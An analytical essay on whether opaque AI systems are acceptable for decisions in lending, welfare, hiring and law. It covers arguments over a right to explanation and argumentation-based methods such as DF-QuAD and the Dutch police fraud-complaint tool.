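The shop saves €400 with the opaque model. It isn't much, but the shop gains nothing from reasons that no customer will read, so it has no cause to give the money up. For the agency, the number of errors left is

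decisions × error rate × (1 − share corrected)

and the less accurate model does better, because people who can see the reasons for a decision can find the mistakes in it. With the opaque model's figures fixed, the reasoned model leaves fewer errors whenever appeals correct more than 28% of its mistakes.

The result depends heavily on the 10% and 60% figures, which are invented for the example. The example also assumes that people appeal against every kind of error, but hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they should not have received. If half of each model's errors are wrongful awards that nobody challenges, and the percentages apply only to wrongful refusals, the totals are close, with 7,600 errors left by the opaque model and 7,000 by the reasoned one. The reasoned model still leaves far fewer people wrongly refused, 2,000 against 3,600. An agency would choose it if it cared most about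 those people, but might not if it cared most about its budget.

### What financial firms say they do

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 financial firms, AI suppliers and regulators. It found that 37% of the firms counted opacity among the main technical risks of AI, compared with 56% of the regulators. Far more of the firms named data privacy (74%) and false or unreliable outputs (70%). One possible reason, the Centre suggests, is that firms care less about tracing a model's logic as long as they are confident that its outputs are accurate, which is the track-record view.

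Half of the firms said they use explainability methods, 27% said they do not, and the rest were unsure or thought the question did not apply. Suppliers rated just over half of their financial clients as having little or no expertise in these methods. Eric Duflos of CGAP, an organisation that works on access to finance, says in a contribution to the same report that only 23% of firms are actively addressing the lack of explainability. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 50% unless many firms use a method without regarding it as a solution.

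British firms reported more use of such methods in an earlier survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Of the firms that used AI, 81% used some explainability method, most often a form of feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the output, and 88% monitored accuracy or similar measures. Yet 46% of the firms that used AI or planned to said they only partly understood their AI, mainly because they had bought it from other companies, and 34% said they understood it completely. So firms often use explanation methods on systems they do not claim to fully understand, and also rely on test results.

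The same firms rated 62% of their uses of AI as low in materiality and 16% as high, and only 2% of uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey measured materiality mostly from the firm's side, by things like the money at stake, the number of customers and the effect on the firm's solvency, so a low rating doesn't rule out harm to an individual, such as a wrongly refused loan.

Banks seem more careful when they think the stakes are high. The Cambridge report describes workshops that the Bank for International Settlements held with banks, insurance supervisors and other authorities, where participants saw little appetite for using generative AI in high-stakes work. In late 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers, held roundtables with some of them about what was slowing their use of AI. But most were content with the existing approach and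 saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

Legal pressure probably explains part of the care firms take over explanation. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that financial institutions give explainable AI a high priority and often choose simple scoring models that their staff can work with. But Górski also identifies the law as one of the main reasons organisations adopt rules on explanation, and cites a survey of AI in legal practice in which effectiveness mattered more than explanation. These findings cover only finance and law, so for film recommendations and advertising, the case that businesses tolerate opacity rests on their incentives.

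### Lending, hiring and insurance

Whether an opaque system is acceptable should not depend on whether a business or a public body uses it. A public library can recommend novels with an opaque network as harmlessly as a business can recommend films, and a private bank can do someone serious harm with one.

A loan applicant who is wrongly refused might lose a home. The bank never finds out whether a person it turned away would have repaid, so it gets no feedback on the mistake. The applicant can try another bank, but that bank may use the same supplier. In the Bank of England's survey, the three largest suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. Unlike film services, lenders in many countries are also legally required to give reasons.

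Hiring has the same gap in its feedback, since an employer sees how well its new staff perform but not how the rejected candidates would have done. Huang and Grote list what people might want to know about a company that filters job applications with a model: how it uses the output, whether race or gender played a part, whether the model works equally well for different groups, and whether it protects privacy. The company could answer most of these questions by testing the whole system, but those tests wouldn't show whether it was right to reject a particular candidate.

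Insurance involves both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions. A driver who gets a slightly high quote can compare it with others in a few minutes, so an opaque pricing model may do little harm. A refusal of health cover is much closer to the loan case. The firms in the Bank of England's survey seem to recognise this to some extent, since the uses they rated as highly material were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance.

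### Whether a readable model would do as well

All of this assumes a trade-off between accuracy and understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones, so for high-stakes decisions developers should build a model that people can read instead of explaining one that they cannot. If the benefits agency's reasoned model were as accurate as its opaque one, it would also err in 8% of cases, and 3,200 errors would remain after appeals instead of 4,000.

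In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) agree that interpretable models, meaning simple ones such as linear regressions and decision trees with few branches, are better than after-the-fact explanations. But they hold that in some cases, in medicine and elsewhere, the most accurate system cannot be that simple, and that lawmakers should admit the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The pneumonia network is an example, since it predicted deaths better than the interpretable alternatives.

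The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "often" and "in some cases" can both be true. For data in a table, whether a readable model can match an opaque one depends largely on how the columns combine. On the modified loan card, time in the job reduces the points lost for a career break, and the card is still readable. A readable model can include every such combination if repayment depends on a handful of them, but not if it depends on thousands of small ones. A bank can find out which is true of its own customers by training both kinds of model and testing them on the same held-out files. Many lenders prefer simple models, which suggests that any loss of accuracy is bearable, but doesn't show that there is none.

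The most common type of model in the Bank of England's survey, with 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. One small tree is easy to read, but hundreds added together are hard to follow. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, made up 10%, so in British finance too, the opaque alternative is usually not a language model.

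Rudin's claim is hard to apply to language models, because text isn't divided into columns with fixed meanings. A model can assign points to "debt" in a table because it means the same thing in every row, but the meaning of a word in a letter depends on the words around it. "The applicant owes the bank €8,000" and "The bank owes the applicant €8,000" contain the same words, so a model that assigned points to each word would score them equally, although one describes a debt and the other an asset. A readable model could have rules for word order, but nobody has a set of rules that covers everything people write in letters and is short enough to read. A language model also has to produce text, and no scorecard or short decision tree can write a reply to the applicant.

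A bank that receives letters could still use a language model only to fill in the table, and let the scorecard decide. The applicant could then check each entry against what they wrote. This works for loans because the bank knows in advance which facts it needs. It would be much harder for an employer judging a letter of recommendation, where what matters may not fit any column the employer thought to include.

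## The argument that some decisions must rest on reasons

When a bank predicts that a customer will repay, the customer's later payments show whether the prediction was right. But no later event shows whether a court was right that a law covered someone's claim, or that a defendant deserved a suspended sentence. A ruling is correct if the law and the facts support it, and checking that means examining the reasons for it. Many lawyers and philosophers therefore hold that courts and public bodies need more than a system with a good record of correct outputs.

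### Predicting a decision and taking one

In *Can Computers Argue Like a Lawyer?*, a lecture at Utrecht University, Prakken (2024) distinguishes predicting a legal decision from making one, drawing on earlier work with Floris Bex. Someone predicting a ruling can use any information that helps forecast it, but judges must justify their rulings on legal grounds, which do not include statistical correlations.

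The best-known predictor is a program that Aletras and colleagues built in 2016 for the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, it predicted whether the court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right 79% of the time, which impressed many lawyers and journalists, although Prakken points out that flipping a coin would give 50% on a yes/no question. The program learned by counting word combinations in the court's decisions and relating them to the outcomes. In a 2020 follow-up study, Medvedeva and colleagues found that the three combinations that best predicted a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant".

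None of these is a reason to find a violation. "The first applicant" presumably appears when several people bring a case together, and the number of people complaining about a government's conduct doesn't make that conduct a breach of the Convention.

The phrases matter more than the 79% figure, because even a program that was right 99% of the time could rely on clues like these. If judges then started to follow the program, its accuracy would rise to 100%, but only because it would be predicting its own output. The test also compares the program's predictions with judges' past decisions, so copying a common judicial mistake counts as a correct prediction.

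In Prakken's sentencing example, a judge considers it relevant whether the accused would lose a job by going to prison. Unemployment correlates with where people live, so a program trained on past sentences would find a link between a defendant's address and prison, and it might predict the sentences quite well. But no judge could tell one defendant that he must go to prison because he lives in the Bronx, while his accomplice gets a conditional sentence because he lives on Manhattan's Upper East Side. The judge would have to find out whether each of them has a job.

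Prakken accepts that such programs can help scholars study courts as a whole, for example by revealing that judges' political preferences affect their rulings. He objects to using them to support judges or lawyers in individual cases.

The distinction is less sharp in lending, because a prediction, such as a 20% risk of non-payment, can itself be a reason to refuse a loan. The bank would still have to say why it trusts that figure and why 20% is too much. Górski compares a bank that uses a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. Polish courts rarely depart from expert opinions, but a court cannot justify its judgment just by saying that an expert has decided the case.

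### How someone finds a decision and how they justify it

Müller holds that "why?" asks for reasons as well as causes, and traces the worry about opacity to the everyday expectation that people justify their decisions. People expect more justification when more is at stake. The demands are highest, and often written down, in legal decisions and safety-critical work. Müller thinks the people who use an AI system need to be able to explain the decisions they based on it, but he does not expect the system to explain its own reasoning.

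Górski makes the same point by distinguishing the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the context of justification, which is the set of reasons for accepting it. The mathematicians used a network to find a theorem about knots, then justified it with a proof. A judge may reach a view through intuition or even prejudice, and then has to support it with legal sources. Nobody expects a record of which neurons fired in the judge's brain, but Górski thinks technical explanations of AI systems often offer something similar.

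In studies by Górski and colleagues, lawyers looked at texts in which a program had marked the passages that mattered most to its classification. They were unsure what to make of the markings because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. A loan applicant who learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection still does not know whether the bank was entitled to count age at all. Górski argues that if the law accepts such a figure as an explanation, the result is a "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies but the applicant gains nothing usable.

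Górski expects a justification to state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and to connect them by an argument. In the version of the loan case where the applicant owes €9,000 and the law forbids the bank to count parental leave, the bank could write that its rules require 50 points and that the applicant has only 47, after 27 points for debt are deducted from the 74 for income and time in the job. It should also explain why it considers debt relevant to repayment. The applicant could then dispute the debt figure, the rule or the arithmetic.

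### What follows if the two can come apart

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe the same split as one between two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John thinks he may have caught a disease and donates blood to get it tested, because that is easier than seeing his doctor. This explains why he donated but doesn't justify it, because a test at the doctor's would not have put patients at risk.

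Some argue that institutions usually need normative reasons, which are reasons that justify a decision. When an American appeals court reviews a trial judge's decision, it checks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the judge made legal errors. It does not try to find out what moved the judge, even if the appeal judges suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, tends to favour the police. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, apply this to public administration. They argue that the reasons that count are the institution's, and that an official's private motives may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision in law.

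If this is right, a court or public agency could use an opaque network in a system like the one Brożek and colleagues sketched, which acts on a proposal only if it finds a legal argument to support that proposal. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting their agency, and that inscrutable predictions compromise this. In a passage that Slosser and Olsen quote, they say that administrative law is concerned with the factors that the decision-maker actually considered. One can ask people for their reasons and then question their answers, so they are not black boxes in this respect.

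A separate justification protects applicants less when the rules leave the bank more choice. If the bank must lend to everyone with 50 points, nobody can justify refusing an applicant who has 50, whatever the network proposed. But suppose the bank may decide either way on scores from 45 to 49. Of 200 applicants in that range, 100 have taken parental leave. The network refuses 80 of those 100 and 30 of the others. The bank can truthfully tell each of the 110 people it refuses that their score was below 50 and that its rules permit a refusal. Anyone who reviewed only one of these explanations would find nothing wrong with it, because the effect of parental leave would show only in a comparison with the people who got loans.

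As an exception, Babic and colleagues admit that the appeals court would want to know if someone had bribed the trial judge, however good the written reasons were. Evidence that parental leave drove the refusals seems relevant in the same way. They also imagine a health service that treats the sickest patients first, finds that this produces a racial imbalance, and switches to treating the poorest. The switch may balance the totals, but the service owes people a reason for it. A reason given to one person should therefore apply to everyone with the same facts, and the bank would have to explain why 47 points were enough for one applicant and too few for another. A letter about a single case cannot show whether the bank meets that standard.

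### Informed self-advocacy

None of this shows that people have a right to reasons. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) sets three conditions for such a right. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden.

Vredenburgh is concerned with people's interest in informed self-advocacy, meaning their ability to have a say in the rules, plan their behaviour around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these, because he never learns the charge or the rules of the court. The argument covers institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, including private ones that distribute important goods, so it can apply to a bank as well as a court.

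People often need to know the reasons for a decision before they can show that it was mistaken. Vredenburgh discusses a man who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on the employers' personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a parent with legal training. A candidate who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful sign of it. Without that reason, she has little to contest. The loan applicant is in the same position until someone at the bank explains why it thinks a career break predicts missed payments.

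According to Vredenburgh, people mostly need information about the system for this purpose. They should know the relevant rules, the main reasons for them, and what generally leads to a good result. They do not usually need to know what motivated a particular decision. The main evidence comes from an Australian program that sent out notices of welfare debt. It spread a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The program would assign an income of A$1,000 to each fortnight, including those with no income, and calculate that the person had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes in their own cases without further explanation.

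The Australian method was arithmetic that could be stated in one sentence, but a large network has no such method to publish. Vredenburgh suggests giving people the rules of a simpler model that imitates the network, and says such explanations are possible and cheap. That seems optimistic, because a simple model can match the network for most applicants and still be wrong about the one who asks for an explanation. Vredenburgh acknowledges that sometimes no adequate simplification exists. If the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right to an explanation prohibits opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to comply with the rules. If the decision hands out a benefit, such as one job among many, rougher explanations may be enough.

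People would also get free help from experts such as caseworkers. Indiana's pilot of automated welfare eligibility sent people denial notices with the words "failure to cooperate". Under the old system, they could have called a caseworker and learned which form or signature was missing. A caseworker who sees many files can also notice patterns that no single claimant could.

### The legitimacy of power

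Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, starts from power instead of the individual's interests. States and companies use computational systems, which Lazar calls "automatic authorities", to determine what people may know, what they may have and what their options are. Lazar argues that new or intensified power over people is generally permissible only if those who hold it have proper authority and use it through legitimate procedures.

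This leads to what Lazar calls a publicity requirement: reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that these conditions hold. Suppose a benefits agency's network has never relied on anything improper, but neither the public nor its representatives can establish this. The agency then fails Lazar's requirement, even if all its decisions were correct.

This explanation is owed to all members of the community, not just the person who was refused. The argument therefore strongly supports publishing information about the system: who authorised it, what it is for, which considerations it may use and how anyone can check that it keeps to them. It gives less support to sending each applicant a personal letter. An agency might meet the requirement by letting independent reviewers study a sample of its decisions, although the reviewers would still need reasons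 for those decisions.

### Finding mistakes

Reasons also help people find errors, which officials often make even when the rules are public. Prakken cites Dutch research from the 1980s and 1990s that found legal defects in more than half of decisions on social assistance applications.

Deeks (2019), in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American judges should demand explanations when an agency relies on an algorithm, and when a court uses one to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Explanations can expose errors and bias, and a defendant who cannot learn what a prediction was based on may be unable to challenge it. Sentencing judges also have reason to ask for explanations, since they must give grounds for their sentences, which another court may reverse.

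The most direct argument for explaining individual decisions is that an explanation can reveal a particular mistake that may not show up in any statistic. This purpose is also the easiest to achieve by other means. An applicant who sees the file can spot a clerk's typing error, and an audit may reveal a mistake that affects a whole group. Explanations are necessary only for finding errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

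### Whether institutions owe this much

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations would be valuable but doubts that there is a right to them. On Taylor's account, explaining a decision requires identifying a factor that made a difference to it, at a level of detail that suits the purpose. A rejected mortgage applicant may learn that a short loan history made the difference, but to judge whether that was fair, the applicant needs to know why loan history counts. It might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might count only because it correlates with wealth.

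Taylor sees three problems with demanding this from automated systems. The factors that made a difference may be impossible to extract from a complex system. The system also has no reasons of its own to give. Finally, institutions would face far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever did.

Showing which factors made a difference to a decision is a technical problem whose difficulty varies by system. Górski and Slosser and Olsen believe that the institution owes the justification, and if so, it matters less that the machine has no reasons. Taylor objects that institutions often hide their reasons too. But institutions choose this secrecy, and a law can forbid it.

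The comparison with bank managers is a reasonable objection to a general right to explanation that would cover video recommendations as well as mortgages. It is much weaker in the settings where people most want reasons. Judges already give reasons, and the law in many places requires agencies and lenders to do so. Vredenburgh takes this as evidence that the burden is bearable. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, defend a "symmetry thesis" that avoids a double standard. They hold that people have a general moral right to an explanation when a choice significantly affects them and they do not understand it, whoever or whatever made the choice, and that machines create no special right beyond this.

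Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, that is enough to object to it, even if nobody knows why it does so. This is a good way to evaluate a whole system, and it would expose the bank that refused 80 of 100 applicants who had taken leave, but it protects individuals less well. Suppose the bank lends to people who have taken leave at the same overall rate as to everyone else. The network could still have refused one of them because of the leave and accepted another who should not have got a loan, and the rates would still match. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

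Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) go further in *No right to an explanation*. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right to a higher-level explanation of an entire automated system, and a right based on public reason, the idea that those who exercise political power owe citizens reasons they can accept. They argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people want from it. They also object that its supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar matters in science policy.

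They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to one. It is hard to establish how rare these cases are, because figures for known errors leave out the errors that only an explanation would reveal. Rarity also doesn't settle the question, since a right of appeal is worth having even if few people ever need it. The objection does count against requiring a full explanation of every decision when people could request one if they had grounds for concern.

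Babic and colleagues suggest requiring justifications for some decisions but not others. In their view, nobody needs a justification for each trade that a financial algorithm makes, but a patient whom a hospital refuses scarce treatment may have a right to one. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification as they would for an appeal. They argue that a duty to justify decisions forces the institution to commit to a statement that others can challenge, makes people stop and think, and shows respect for the person who loses out. They also warn that a justification can serve merely to placate people, which would be a poor reason to require one.

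### Justifying the rule or the case

An institution can try to justify either the process it follows or the results, and Babic and colleagues leave open which matters more. They imagine a queue for kidneys with 50 White patients, all in their fifties and in poor health, and 50 Black patients, all in their twenties and in good health. An algorithm puts every White patient ahead of every Black patient. Tom, who is Black, is in position 57. That result seems hard to justify, and a technical account of how the algorithm produced it would not help. In practice, nobody would believe the defence that the order came from a fair lottery, since a fair lottery would put all 50 White patients first about once in 10²⁹ draws. But in an emergency, with vaccines in short supply, Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be justifiable whatever its result.

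For many decisions, justifying the rule mostly justifies the decision in a particular case. If deducting points for debt is defensible and the applicant's debt is correctly recorded, the bank has little more to explain. This is because the rule is written on the scorecard, and anyone can check whether the bank applied it.

The bank can justify using a network by citing its test results. Those results may satisfy a regulator who wants to know whether the bank should use the network at all, but the applicant learns from them only that the refusal came from a system that is usually right. A lottery also produces results without reasons, but its outcome doesn't depend on anything about the entrants, so a loser can ask only whether the draw was fair. The network's refusal did depend on something in the applicant's file, so the applicant can reasonably ask what it was and whether it should have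 counted.

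## The argument that the decision should be computed from explicit arguments

One response is to compute the decision from explicit arguments instead of leaving it to the network. The bank would write out the arguments for and against the loan, and a short calculation would produce the decision from them. The reasons in the refusal letter would then be the actual reasons for the decision, because the calculation would have used nothing else.

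Computing the decision from explicit arguments goes further than the two-part system that Brożek and colleagues sketched, which can find a good argument for a refusal that the network reached for a bad reason. If the arguments themselves produce the decision, there is no earlier decision to justify after the fact.

The idea comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents information as arguments and works out which can be accepted when they conflict.

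### What the applicant needs in order to object

Prakken describes an argument as having premises, a conclusion and a reasoning step from the premises to the conclusion. Lawyers often use a rule as the reasoning step, such as "if there is an offer and an acceptance, there is a valid contract". In the loan case, the premise is that the applicant had a career break, the rule is that interrupted work predicts default, and the conclusion is that the bank should refuse.

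To contest this argument, the applicant needs to see more than those three lines.

| What the bank states | In the loan case | A possible challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each premise and its source | One career break, according to the employment record | The record is wrong |
| The rule and its source | Interrupted work predicts default, according to the bank's lending policy | The bank has no evidence for this |
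| Exceptions to the rule | Breaks for military service do not count | Parental leave should not count either |
| Answers to counter-arguments | The applicant paid past debts on time, but those debts were small | One of them was a car loan |

The outcome also has to depend on these statements. If the applicant defeats every reason given for the refusal and the bank still refuses, the refusal was not based on those reasons.

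*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) divides a contestable system into five parts. A model makes the decision, and an explanation method shows how. The person who objects supplies grounds, meaning evidence or reasons for the objection. The two sides need a way to interact, such as a conversation or a structured exchange of messages. A method of redress lets the system change its decision or its rules when an objection succeeds.

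The scorecard has a model and an explanation, but it lacks the other three. The applicant can read "career break, minus 10 points", but the card has no place to enter "this was parental leave" and no rule for what should happen next. Leofante and colleagues similarly complain that most existing explanation methods give one answer, allow no follow-up questions, and reveal nothing about the steps that led to the decision.

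Their own example is a loan model in which someone who has a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed. The model grants loans to these people and refuses everyone else. An applicant could object to the refusal itself, for instance with evidence that an employer had encouraged the break for training. They could do this without an explanation of the model, but they could make a better case if they knew that the break was the problem. An applicant could also object to a rule as the bank applied it to them. A feature attribution would show only that career breaks mattered, while the rules show that any break, including parental leave, ends continuous employment. A regulator could object to the whole model without mentioning any applicant. If one of these objections succeeded, the bank could add an exception for training and parental leave to the definition of continuous employment.

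### Argument graphs

An argument graph is a set of arguments with links showing which ones attack or support others. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the best-known version in 1995. Its links represent only attacks, and it ignores the arguments' content. A separate rule determines which arguments to accept. One cautious rule works in rounds. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments are undecided.

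*Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024), a doctoral thesis on AI for the Dutch police, gives the example of John, who wants to buy a bicycle from an online seller. John pays after the seller sends him a tracking code, but three days later the bicycle has not arrived. He argues that he is a victim of fraud, because he paid, will probably never receive anything, and may have been deceived with the code. A police officer replies that the postal company is on strike, so the bicycle will come eventually. No argument attacks the officer's, so the officer's argument is accepted and John's is rejected. If John then showed that the strike had ended two weeks earlier, the officer's argument would be rejected and John's would be accepted again.

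People can attack an argument at its premise, its inference or its conclusion. Suppose a lender argues that an applicant is unlikely to repay a loan because they took a career break. The applicant could attack the premise by showing that a clerk misread two dates and there was no break. They could attack the conclusion by giving a reason to believe the opposite, such as that they have always paid debts on time. They could also attack the inference by accepting that there was a break but denying that the lender's rule about career breaks covers parental leave. This would remove a reason to think they won't repay, without showing that they will.

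Each attack requires different evidence. Payslips might settle whether there was a break, but they don't help decide whether parental leave should count. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) combines two kinds of attack in an example adapted from a Dutch police system. A complaint about a web shop normally leads to an investigation. If the customer retracts the complaint, that rule no longer applies, which attacks the inference. But if the police already know the shop's owner, the customer cannot retract the complaint. This attacks the premise of the first attack, so the investigation goes ahead.

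### Calculating a decision from the graph

Accepting or rejecting whole arguments works badly when both sides have a point and one is stronger. Other methods therefore give each argument a number between 0 and 1. In a widely used one, called DF-QuAD, every argument has a starting score, which says how strong it is before anyone supports or attacks it. The method first combines all the arguments on the same side:

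combined strength = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the strengths of the individual arguments. With only one argument, the combined strength is just that argument's strength, and with none it is 0. If b is the starting score of the claim, S the combined strength of its supporters and A that of its attackers, the final strength is

b + (1 − b) × (S − A) if the supporters are at least as strong

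b − b × (A − S) if the attackers are stronger

Suppose the claim is "refuse the loan", with a neutral starting score of 0.5, and the bank refuses if the final strength is above 0.5. The argument "interrupted work predicts default" supports the claim with a strength of 0.6, and "debts were paid on time" attacks it with 0.3. The result is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.65

so the bank refuses. The applicant now attacks the supporting argument with "the break was parental leave, which may not count", which has a strength of 0.9. The calculation starts with the argument under attack:

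0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06

and then moves up to the claim:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.06) = 0.38

The refusal fails. The applicant did not need to know anything about how a network works, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, prove a property of DF-QuAD that ensures that adding an argument on the applicant's side, or raising the score of an existing one, can never make the refusal stronger. But a good objection can still fail. In the loan case, the argument about parental leave overturns the refusal only if it scores at least 0.5.

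### The Dutch police tool

The Dutch police have used a system based on arguments since September 2019, according to *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* (2025) in the government's Algorithm Register. They receive tens of thousands of complaints a year about fake web shops and dishonest online sellers. Many used to lack facts that analysts needed, so the analysts had to contact people again. The tool picks out basic facts from what a complainant types into an online form, asks the complainant to confirm them, and builds arguments for and against fraud. It then advises the complainant to file the complaint or to do something else, such as contact a legal help desk.

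One of its rules, as simplified in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025), is that people are usually victims of fraud if they paid for a product, waited long enough, received nothing and were not dealing with a trusted shop. The word "usually" leaves room for counter-arguments.

The tool also determines when to stop asking questions. Suppose someone has waited three months for a parcel but has not said whether they paid for it. The tool asks, because the answer could change the conclusion. If they did not pay, no further fact could turn the case into fraud, so it stops asking. Checking whether further facts could change the conclusion can take very long when there are many rules and unknown facts. *Approximating Stability for Applied Argument-based Inquiry* (Odekerken, Bex and colleagues, 2022) presents a faster approximate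 method. It sometimes fails to detect that a conclusion is settled, so the user has to answer an extra question, but it never treats a conclusion as settled too early. The exact method from 2025 is also fast enough for online use on real data.

The tool's most useful feature for contesting a decision is that it can show which legal rules led to a question and why it skipped another. The loan applicant lacks this kind of information. But the stakes are much lower than in lending, because people can ignore the advice and the police process every complaint regardless of it. The register does not list how often the advice is right. Prakken also notes that the tool can treat people's statements as true because the police will investigate the facts later. A bank that refuses a loan usually doesn't investigate afterwards.

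The tool is also small. The version in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) has 43 rules and can query 30 facts.

### Letting a language model write the arguments

Freedman and colleagues avoid writing rules by hand. To check whether a claim is true, their "argumentative language models" use a language model to write a short argument for the claim and another against it. In some versions, the model also writes arguments for and against each of those. The model then rates how convincing each argument is, from 0% to 100%. Finally, DF-QuAD calculates the strength of the claim, and the program classifies the claim as true if the result is above 0.5.

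A user can change the graph and run the calculation again. In one example, the system wrongly rejected a true claim because a fallacious opposing argument had a score of 0.9. When the user lowered that score to 0.5, the verdict changed to "true".

The researchers tested the method on claims about common misconceptions, claims that take several steps to check, and medical exam questions. Each test had 500 claims, half of them true, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The table gives results for two OpenAI models from 2024, which are much weaker than today's. The ranges cover versions of the method with one and two layers of arguments.

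| Model and test | Asked directly | Written reasoning first | Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | Arguments, model sets the starting score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, misconceptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, several steps | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.74–0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini, medical | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, medical | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.80–0.83 |

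Freedman and colleagues conclude that the method performs about as well as the alternatives. That is fair for the last column, since with 500 claims a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. But it is not true of the column before it, where the claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and only the arguments count, because GPT-4o loses about ten points there on the medical claims.

In the more accurate versions, the model also assigns the claim a confidence score before any argument is considered, and nobody can see what that score is based on. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from the one part of the graph that has no reasons attached, which makes the decision harder to contest. The model may have information that it leaves out of its arguments, or it may be bad at judging how strong they are.

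### Challenges that change later cases

If the applicant wins the argument about parental leave, the next applicant who took parental leave should not have to win it again. With argumentative language models they would have to, because the model writes a new graph of arguments for every case.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, March 2026) presents a method that addresses this. The method builds one general graph in advance for each possible decision, and each argument in the graph has a condition for when it applies. For a new case, a language model reads the description and fills in a list of facts. The program then removes the arguments whose conditions are not met and runs DF-QuAD on the rest. A correction to the general graph therefore applies to all later cases.

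The researchers tested the method on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model built graphs for nine treatments from four sets of clinical guidelines. The researchers then made up 360 patients who differed in age, general health, sex, tumour location and one genetic marker, and compared the recommendations for these patients with rules that an oncologist had reviewed.

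In one case, the system ranked surgery and a strong course of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. The researchers slightly raised the scores of the arguments against the radiotherapy and lowered those of the arguments for it. The graph already contained the right argument against surgery, but the language model had failed to apply it to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. They fixed this by rewording the descriptions of two facts that the model had to look for. Across all 360 patients, the share of recommendations that matched the oncologist's rules rose from 0.80 to 0.88, about the same as when asking the same model directly.

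I think this is the most promising result for the argument view, because it shows that correcting one case can help people who never complained. But it is a single demonstration, by researchers who knew the right answers. Those answers also came from general rules, so correcting one rule was likely to fix many cases at once, and a mistaken correction would have spread just as far. In lending, someone would need the authority to approve each change to the general graph, and people it might harm should have a chance to object.

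The method was also unreliable. Its match rate ranged from 0.44 to 0.88 across 16 versions, which differed in the language model and in how they built the graphs. A bank would have to test its version thoroughly even though the arguments are readable.

### Putting a Bayesian network in charge

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, June 2026) also proposes moving the decision out of the language model, but uses a Bayesian network, which works with probabilities instead of arguments. A Bayesian network is a diagram of named variables, such as employment status and income, with arrows that show which ones depend on which. Each variable has a table of probabilities. Despite the similar name, a Bayesian network is not a neural network. Experts and legal authorities would draw up the diagram before anyone used it.

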